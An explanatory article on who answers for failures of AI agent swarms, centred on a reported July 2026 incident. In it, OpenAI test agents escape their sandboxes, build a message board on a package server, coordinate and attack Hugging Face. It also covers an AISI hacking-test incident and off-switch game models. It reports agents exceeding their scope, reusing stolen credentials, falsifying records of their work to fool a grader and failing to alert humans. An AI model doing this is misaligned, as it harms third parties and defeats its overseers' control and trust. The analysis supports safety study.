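# Accountability for AI agent swarms: failures that developers did not foresee, and who answers for them

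## Agents that share knowledge, and what it means to answer for them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can work through a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. An agent swarm is a large number of agents that act at the same time and affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Swarms sometimes cause harm that nobody foresaw when testing the agents individually, and people disagree about who should answer for it. In the best-known case, in July 2026, about 700 agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep those agents apart.

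### What an agent consists of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and passes the results back as new input. The scaffold supplies extras such as particular tools, a memory and access to outside services. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the model reads what happened before planning the next one.

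A coding agent told to fix a bug might read some files, change a line, run the tests, find that one still fails and try a different change. No programmer wrote out that sequence beforehand. Programmers do specify the sequence of steps in an ordinary automated pipeline, which is why Reid and colleagues do not count such pipelines as agents. The people who set up an agent choose its goal, tools and permissions, but its steps depend on the results it gets along the way. The same starting point can also lead to different steps, because models generate text partly by chance.

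One model can also run as many copies, called instances. Each instance has its own context, meaning the instructions, messages and results it is currently working from. Two instances of the same model can therefore hold different information and still have the same weaknesses.

### Orchestrators, peers and shared infrastructure

The simplest way to organise several agents is to put one in charge. This orchestrator receives the whole task, splits it among subagents and merges their results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the subagents generally cannot see the full task, so a bad plan from the orchestrator spoils the work of every subagent.

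A group of peers has no such centre. The agents share a goal, exchange messages often and divide the work among themselves, as when several specialised agents try to diagnose a fault in a power network. The group covers more of the problem than one agent would, but its members can also persuade one another to accept the same mistake.

Agents may also have separate tasks and no reason to communicate, yet use the same infrastructure. A company's personnel, finance and IT departments might each install an agent that draws on common databases and budgets. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in 2026, they found that organisations rarely build agents to coordinate, except in coding tools that start several agents at once. Otherwise, agents mostly encountered each other through documents, calendars and code.

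OpenAI's agents were supposed to be kept apart, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they built a message board inside an internal store of software packages and began to collaborate. Developers therefore can't be sure that agents will stay in the arrangement designed for them.

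Sources use the word "swarm" in different ways. In the 2025 Gradient Institute study, it means a group of peers that somebody designed. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, from September 2026, applies it to agents that might collaborate in harmful ways. *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) suggests that rogue agents may be forming tribes instead. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026), written with Harry Law, defines unruly swarms as populations whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning agents individually, that is, by making each one act in line with human values. This definition leaves room for other ways to predict the behaviour, since something invisible in a single agent might still show up when someone tests the group.

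### How knowledge passes between agents

A shared channel is anything through which one agent's findings reach another. Developers build some channels for the purpose:

- direct messages, either in free text or in a form with fixed fields;
- an orchestrator's instructions and the results that subagents return;
- a group chat or a common memory;
- a directory of tools that one agent publishes and others use.

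Other channels exist for some different reason, and agents pass information through them anyway:

- files, calendars and code repositories;
- servers and caches that store software;
- web pages and forum posts that one agent writes and another later reads;
- prices, ratings and other public signals that shift when agents act on them.

Agents that share knowledge can also spread false beliefs. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies each have a computer and a memory, and share a chat and file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when o3, an OpenAI model, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look the list up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and each agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, so the false belief spread without any message.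 According to Reid and colleagues, the four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find.

Channels can also appear after launch. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security group, planted hidden instructions that caused an agent to set up a new chat connection and take messages from a bot the attackers controlled. Agents also increasingly write the tools that other agents use. The UK AI Security Institute studied tool servers built on MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A developer's pre-launch list of intended channels may therefore be incomplete within weeks.

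### Interaction failures and correlated failures

A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong, such as a flight-booking agent picking the wrong date. The risk depends on how often the failure happens and how much damage it does.

An interaction failure is a harmful outcome that arises from what agents do to or learn from one another, and that no agent would have produced alone. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text summary that is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes, as is usually the case, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Neither agent malfunctioned in any obvious way. A form with required fields would have prevented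 the error, because the booking agent would have found the blanks and asked for the missing details.

A correlated failure happens when many agents make the same error at once because they share a model, a context or a source of information. Suppose a firm has three agents check each invoice and pays it if two of them approve. The vote helps only if the agents make different mistakes. In a study cited by the Gradient Institute, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Three copies of one model would presumably give the same wrong answer even more often.

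The two kinds can combine. For example, thousands of shopping agents could be looking for the cheapest electricity supplier. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it at once because they respond to the same signal. The swamped supplier raises its price, and the agents move on to the next one, which does the same. Each switch makes sense for the individual customer, but together the switches make demand swing from supplier to supplier.

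Forms with fixed fields help against misunderstandings, and a mix of models helps against shared blind spots, though the phantom list spread in the AI Village despite its mix of models. Because of both kinds of failure, we can't infer that a group is safe from the fact that each agent in it is safe. In the jargon, safety does not compose. This logical point doesn't establish how often safe agents form an unsafe group in practice.

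### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

In everyday use, "responsible" can mean accountable, morally responsible or liable. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened, accept judgement on it and put it right. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which on most accounts depends on whether a person had some control over the outcome and knew, or should have known, what might follow. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty for it, and it is strict when it applies without proof of fault.

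The manager who runs the booking system is accountable for the Sydney ticket, which means she has to find out what went wrong, tell the contractor and fix the system. But she may deserve no blame if the agents had worked well for months and she had checked them sensibly. The company may owe the contractor something for a lost day's work whether or not she is to blame.

None of these duties can usefully rest on the agent. An AI "is not sanctionable", as Reid and colleagues put it, because dismissal and lawsuits do not deter it and an instance may exist for only a few minutes. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the safeguards around it. The candidates are usually the developer, which trains the model or builds an agent from it, and the deployer, which puts the agent to work. OpenAI was both in July 2026, while a bank that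 rents a model to process loan applications is only a deployer.

Naming a party for each agent works well when one agent caused the harm. Attribution means identifying that agent and, through it, the responsible person or organisation. In a swarm, there may be no single agent to identify, because harm can result from many actions that were each reasonable and none of which was decisive. An investigator can then attribute the harm only to the whole set of agents. Organisations can prepare for this by assigning accountability to a role in advance, such as the owner of the system or the person who approved its launch. This is easiest when all the agents belong to one organisation.

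### Three settings and the loss of control between them

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum of common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs its own claims-processing agents. The insurer sets the agents' goals and permissions, controls the network and the files, and holds all the logs. It can test the complete system before launch, and it can switch everything off. This authority does not guarantee that anyone understands what the agents are doing, since they can act faster than people can review, and the record of one decision may be scattered across many instances.

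Under *federated governance*, several organisations place agents in a common environment under agreed rules, as sellers might in an online marketplace. Each organisation governs its own agents but cannot inspect anyone else's. Its logs cover only its own systems, and it cannot test the whole system without the others' cooperation. It also loses the power to undo its agents' actions on its own. In one of the study's examples, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit during negotiations. The agent, which checked the limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. If the seller were another department of the company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

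In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Nobody can vouch for a stranger's agent, require it to carry an identity, or stop it everywhere. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals (the people on whose authority agents act) behind more than 1.5 million agents. An organisation can still restrict its own agents, treat all others as untrusted, and join voluntary identity and reputation schemes, though these schemes are immature.

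According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation moves from one setting to the next by choosing where to deploy. Their own cases suggest that it can also move without choosing to. A company that built a help desk for human customers leaves singular governance as soon as a customer sends an agent instead. If someone tricks an agent into opening an outside connection, its owner enters the open environment without knowing it. OpenAI's agents started under singular governance, where an organisation has the most control, and the attack took them into another company's systems.

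### Who should answer

There are roughly three views on who is responsible. The first is that no developer can foresee every failure of a large group of agents, so an unforeseen failure does not by itself show fault. The second is that failures like the one in July 2026 were foreseeable, and the developer is at fault for not preventing them. The third is that several parties should share responsibility, or that someone should be held responsible without any proof of fault.

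Much turns on what "foreseeable" means. A failure is foreseeable in kind if people could have expected its general type, and foreseeable in detail if they could have expected the particular sequence of events. The other disputed questions are these:

- Do groups of agents fail in regular patterns that a developer could learn in advance?
- How much can testing before deployment reveal, and can a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, cover a whole group?
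- Can investigators trace harm from a swarm back to an agent, and from there to a person or organisation?
- What does the law require of a developer or deployer when nobody foresaw the harm?

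## The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

The attack grew out of a routine test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also available to the public. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release.

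Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them all use an internal package server running Artifactory, a commercial product. Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from the others, so the sandboxes shared a channel from the start, although OpenAI intended the server only to supply software.

### Signs of trouble from May to early July

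In its technical report, OpenAI traces the first message board to 12 May. During training, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It guessed that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

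By 26 May, agents had found a way through the server to the internet, partly by using information on the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not report any action in response. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research job created a repository on Hugging Face with other people's login tokens, which they had found on the public internet. This was more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, though OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents are linked.

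On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the server as an improvised message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop.

It continued for another week, until the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. This time, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the shared login, blocked the flaw that the agents had exploited and set up a fresh copy, which wiped the old messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between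 agents mattered.

Different people at OpenAI knew different parts of what had happened. The repairs suggest that the people who made them were thinking of a server break-in, not a group of agents working together. The repairs closed the holes that the agents had used, but large numbers of agents still shared one server and could see traces of one another. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

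### From the restart to OpenAI's discovery

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated the attack with two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The first agents in their data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Just after midnight, according to OpenAI, an agent reached the public internet again, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages. At around 23:00 on 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for ideas, which started the message board that most of the other agents would use. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

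OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at the time. Greenblatt reports that roughly 1,200 of them had used the message board by the end of 13 July, and that they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent got private data out of a Hugging Face server. Another agent did the same and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. By the afternoon, about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face, and roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. The investigators tracked 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90%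 of them joined, though some may have done so only briefly.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents started with exposed user accounts, gained administrator-level access in parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and copied private data and four private code repositories.

Most of the attackers then stopped, and the investigators could not establish why. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators' software had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

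When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that it was involved. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, ExploitGym was still running. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's infrastructure led staff back to the benchmark. Agents had broken out of the package server's container and were moving through the connected systems, where they read 956 stored secrets that day. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that OpenAI's server appeared in its investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

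OpenAI discovered a week after the attack ended that its agents were responsible. The alert that led to the discovery concerned damage to OpenAI, not to Hugging Face. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of what agents write as they reason, and believes the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

### Why agents gathered on the message board

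ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, despite many attempts in OpenAI's internal evaluations. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

Some unsolved tasks may be solvable, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Nobody made these tasks impossible on purpose, since it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable.

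An agent with a task it cannot finish tends to search more and more widely. It may try to download another version of the program or look for published instructions. In OpenAI's setup, both approaches led to the package server, where the agent could see traces of other agents and eventually their messages. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the board when it allowed them more reasoning. Some had reasoning budgets far larger than those available in OpenAI's products, and many ran for several days. The effects of a large budget and a hopeless task are hard to separate, because an agent that cannot finish keeps using up its budget.

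OpenAI trains its models to communicate through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed its training records after the attack, it found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels, even when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, the frequency of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI calls the combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

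The group then took up a common project because of a mistaken belief about how they would be graded. Within hours of founding the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, yet the agents spent the next few days trying to get around it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked.

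This makes the attack a correlated failure as well as an interaction failure. Agents running on the same model and relying on the same paper shared a wrong idea about the grader. If they had disagreed about it, some might have submitted the flag and finished.

### Coordinators and volunteers

About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent began organising the others. It sent out hundreds of assignments, most of them to explore different ways of fooling the grader. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

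It assigned some of the work in the attack on Hugging Face, but other agents took charge, including the one that had first managed to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They divided the attackers into "lanes", each with its own part of the job. OpenAI had not designed an orchestrator for these agents or set them up as a group of peers. The agents started out unconnected, working on separate tasks, and within a day some had become orchestrators.

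The agents also made rules to avoid interfering with one another. An agent could own a piece of shared infrastructure, ask others not to change it for a while, or veto a plan. One agent asked the board for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, though, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one accepted a signature without checking it.

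Some experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail its own task. For example, a volunteer might try to bring down the program that it was supposed to exploit, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, the agent could not get the original back. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, and they usually approached agents with little budget left. They could be insistent. When one agent tried to put off an experiment that it had promised to run, another told it that its own score was already lost, that the results could save hundreds of others and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but decided to run the experiment anyway.

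Another agent volunteered to trigger a restart of its own computing environment, promised to report the result and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Greenblatt thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. Some of the experiments make no sense for a single agent, because an agent that wrecks its own task learns nothing it can use. However, the group never found a general way to fool the grader, and it is unclear how much of its elaborate organisation was useful.

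### The agents' reasons for joining the attack

The models write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators could read it. This reasoning may not show everything that caused an action, but it is more direct evidence of motive than the action itself. The investigators had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

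| Stated reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the sorting in detail, so small differences mean little. Still, only a quarter of the agents referred to an assignment or a division of labour, which suggests that most attacked without needing orders from the coordinators, and that seeing a promising place to look on the board was enough. Greenblatt also emphasises the agents' general inclination to help their peers. The volunteers are evidence of this, but only about a fifth of the agents in this sample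 gave it as a reason for attacking Hugging Face.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One noted the problem, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Remarks like this suggest that agents were less restrained when they saw others joining in, though we cannot tell from the remarks how many would have held back alone. One agent refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to.

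No agent alerted a human. The investigators searched all the agents' transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these thought it was not their job, and some saw no easy way to reach anyone. Others reported the problem to the message board, which they treated as an authority.

Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, mostly to deceive the automated grader and rarely to deceive people. About 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified passages.

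### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

The two METR staff members and Greenblatt, who is Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. They checked a random sample of messages against the transcripts and estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators put their coverage of activity on the board at a little over 90%. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

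The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

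OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. Both sides agreed on seven questions, which dealt with the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the part that ExploitGym played. The agreement left out several matters:

- the message boards that agents had used in training since May;
- the break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July;
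- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well it investigated the incident and planned its remedies.

There is good independent evidence for what the agents did in July, but the main source for what OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June, and how they reacted, is OpenAI's own report. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also had no obvious motive to invent missed warnings, so the ones it lists are probably real. It is harder to know whether there were others, which would need to be established to judge whether OpenAI was at fault.

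### A smaller incident at the UK AI Security Institute

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began to act against real people and organisations during another hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* identified 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, which involved seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in a single run, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

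In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Agents in different runs also cooperated. One left messages on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, offering to work with any other agent on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had left behind, which later agents found and used. This cooperation was much simpler than the organisation on OpenAI's server, and AISI does not report any coordinators or recruiters. But in both cases, agents turned a place for storing software into a shared channel.

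AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not need to break out of a sandbox to do this. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the disabled filters.

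Difficult tasks again seem to have contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its permitted scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

AISI found out what was happening much faster than OpenAI did. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the agents had been active for three days by then, and AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the test.

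It is uncertain how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation to find out (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though these were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

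## The view that not every failure can be foreseen

On this view, a developer can test its agents carefully, think hard about how they might interact, and still miss a possible failure. The view allows that many failures of agent swarms are predictable. But if it is right, OpenAI was not necessarily careless just because it did not expect its agents to attack Hugging Face.

### More interactions than anyone can list

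About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's main message board in July 2026, which makes 719,400 possible pairs. Testing each pair for one minute, one after another, would take more than 16 months. That leaves out groups of three or more, whose number has 362 digits. An agent's next step also depends on what it has read so far, so the same group can behave differently if its messages arrive in another order. OpenAI also could not have known in advance which of its agents would find one another.

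So a developer cannot examine every case, but engineers seldom do. A traffic engineer can't list every collision that might happen at a crossroads but still knows to put in traffic lights. Even a single chatbot can receive more messages than anyone could test, so if the number of possible cases excused developers, it would excuse almost any software failure. Developers can instead think about classes of failure and deal with a whole class at once. For example, cutting off a shared channel stops all 719,400 pairs from misusing it, so the developer doesn't have to predict which ones would.

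A year before the attack, Reid and colleagues named six classes for agents under one organisation's control:

- one agent's mistakes spreading through the group;
- misunderstandings between agents;
- agents built on similar models failing together;
- agents conforming to one another's errors;
- agents misjudging what others know or want;
- agents with sensible individual goals producing a bad joint result.

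Some of these fit the events of July well. OpenAI's agents shared a mistaken belief about their grader, and some justified the attack by pointing to their peers. But the study mostly set aside agents that deceive people, and its list does not include agents that organise themselves to break into another company. A 2025 study by Hammond and colleagues had covered that gap, warning that groups of agents could combine or collude to develop dangerous abilities that no member has. Anderson points to it in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* and writes, "None of this was unanticipated." The counting argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that developers can foresee failures in detail, but a weak reason to doubt that they can foresee the kinds of failure that might occur. Even a developer that foresees a kind of failure may have no idea how likely it is or how much damage it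 would do.

### Permissions and guarantees that do not add up

Suppose a hospital runs one agent that can read patient records but can't send anything outside, and another that can post on the hospital's website but can't open the records. A tester who examines either agent alone will find no way for it to leak a record. But if the two share a folder, the first can save a summary there and the second can publish it, without either breaking a rule or intending harm.

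Attackers have exploited this. Anderson describes how a hacking group called GTG-1002 got Claude, Anthropic's model, to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out.

The hospital can prevent the leak by asking what its agents could do if they pooled their permissions. This check is easy for someone who knows about the folder, but much harder when nobody realises that the agents are connected, or when the agents can gain new permissions by breaking into systems. OpenAI now warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes of attack that someone assessing each weakness separately may miss.

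The security researcher Daryl McCullough described a subtler version of the problem in *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988). He showed that two systems can each keep a secret on their own but leak it when connected. In a simplified version of his example, each system publicly reports whether it has handled an odd or even number of secret messages. The report reveals nothing, because the system also generates secret messages at random. But if the two systems send all their random messages to each other, both count the same messages, so their reports should match. If the reports differ, an outsider can tell that another secret message has come in from elsewhere.

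McCullough also defined a stricter guarantee that still holds when systems that meet it are connected. Connecting safe systems does not always produce a safe whole, but a developer can look for particular safety properties that do carry over.

### Agents that would each accept an off switch

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, modify it and shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of why an agent might accept this without anyone forcing it. The agent is unsure whether its action would be good for a person. It can act at once, wait for the person's approval or switch itself off. If the person knows whether the action would be good for them and decides rationally, the agent does best by waiting, because the person will allow a useful action and stop a harmful one.

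*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) models two agents with a human overseer who knows the true value of each action but sometimes chooses wrongly. When a single agent asks for approval of an action worth *u*, the overseer approves it with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. If the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it asks for approval only when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. It acts without asking when μ is above that range and switches itself off when μ is below it. When σ and β are both 1, the range runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

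The two agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. They and the overseer receive the same actual payoff, but the agents may expect different payoffs, and each knows what the other believes. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other is off. The pair is corrigible if both waiting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither would gain by changing only its own choice, and if there is no equilibrium in which an agent would rather act or switch off than wait.

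In the main example, each agent controls one of a firm's two advertising campaigns, and a marketing manager oversees both. An agent that acts launches its campaign whatever the manager wants. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the joint payoff is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, and σ and β are 1. The table gives the expected payoffs, with agent 1's first.

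| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), and agent 2 likewise prefers waiting when agent 1 is off. Each agent is therefore corrigible on its own. But when agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by acting (0.41 against 0.39), and once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10 against 0.03). The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to launch without asking. If an agent waits, the manager could run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Each agent acts first to prevent that.

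The result depends on how payoffs combine. If two actions together are worth exactly the sum of what each is worth alone, individually corrigible agents stay corrigible in groups of any size, because the others add the same amount to each of an agent's options. A small departure from that sum can undo this. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait, since 0.4 is within the range. But if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, its action adds 0.55 whenever the other agent acts, so it stops waiting.

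In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the same danger with two rival nations whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each side gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for their governments and 3 if both act, but a side that waits while the other acts gets only 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and fear that the other side won't wait can push them into the worse one, where both act.

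Unlike the agents in these models, OpenAI's agents numbered in the hundreds and communicated constantly, and language models do not reliably calculate expected payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues say that communication could help or make matters worse. They prove that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group, which a developer might well overlook. But anyone who knows the result can watch for its conditions, especially actions whose value depends on what other agents do.

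### When one agent's discovery reaches the rest

If 1,200 isolated agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a particular exploit (a way to take advantage of a security flaw), an average of 1.2 agents will have it. If every finding instead reaches every agent and they all use it, the average rises to about 839.

That average combines two very different outcomes. The chance that at least one agent finds the exploit is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. If one does, perfect sharing gives it to all 1,200 agents. The other 30% of the time, no agent has it. Sharing increases how many agents have the exploit, but not the chance that any agent discovers it.

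Sharing matters even more when an attack needs several discoveries. Suppose it needs three, and each agent has the same 0.1% chance of making each one. If the agents work alone, the chance that any of the 1,200 makes all three is about one in 830,000. If they pool their findings, the group's chance is about 34%. A developer could correctly conclude from individual tests that an agent is very unlikely to carry out the attack alone, and then see the group do it.

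Something like this happened in July, when one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a Hugging Face credential it had taken from the message board to read protected data. On 19 July, agents running on a different model came across key material and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents pooled their work across separate tests, "with unpredictable consequences".

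The arithmetic is too simple in at least two respects. Copies of one model probably search in similar places, so their discoveries are not independent, and no agent is likely to read and use everything on a board with 70,000 messages and files. Anderson also cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where agents must work faster than the defenders and combine flaws.

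A developer that knows its agents share a channel can do this kind of calculation before launch. It will not know the true probabilities or which exploit the agents will find, but it can see that a failure too rare to worry about in one agent may be quite likely in a group.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

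Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads quickly to the next, with little chance to pause or improvise. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each is one more part that can interact with the others.

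OpenAI's test was complex. Agents used a server for software as a message board and reorganised their work around a grader that did not exist. OpenAI notes that security gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks.

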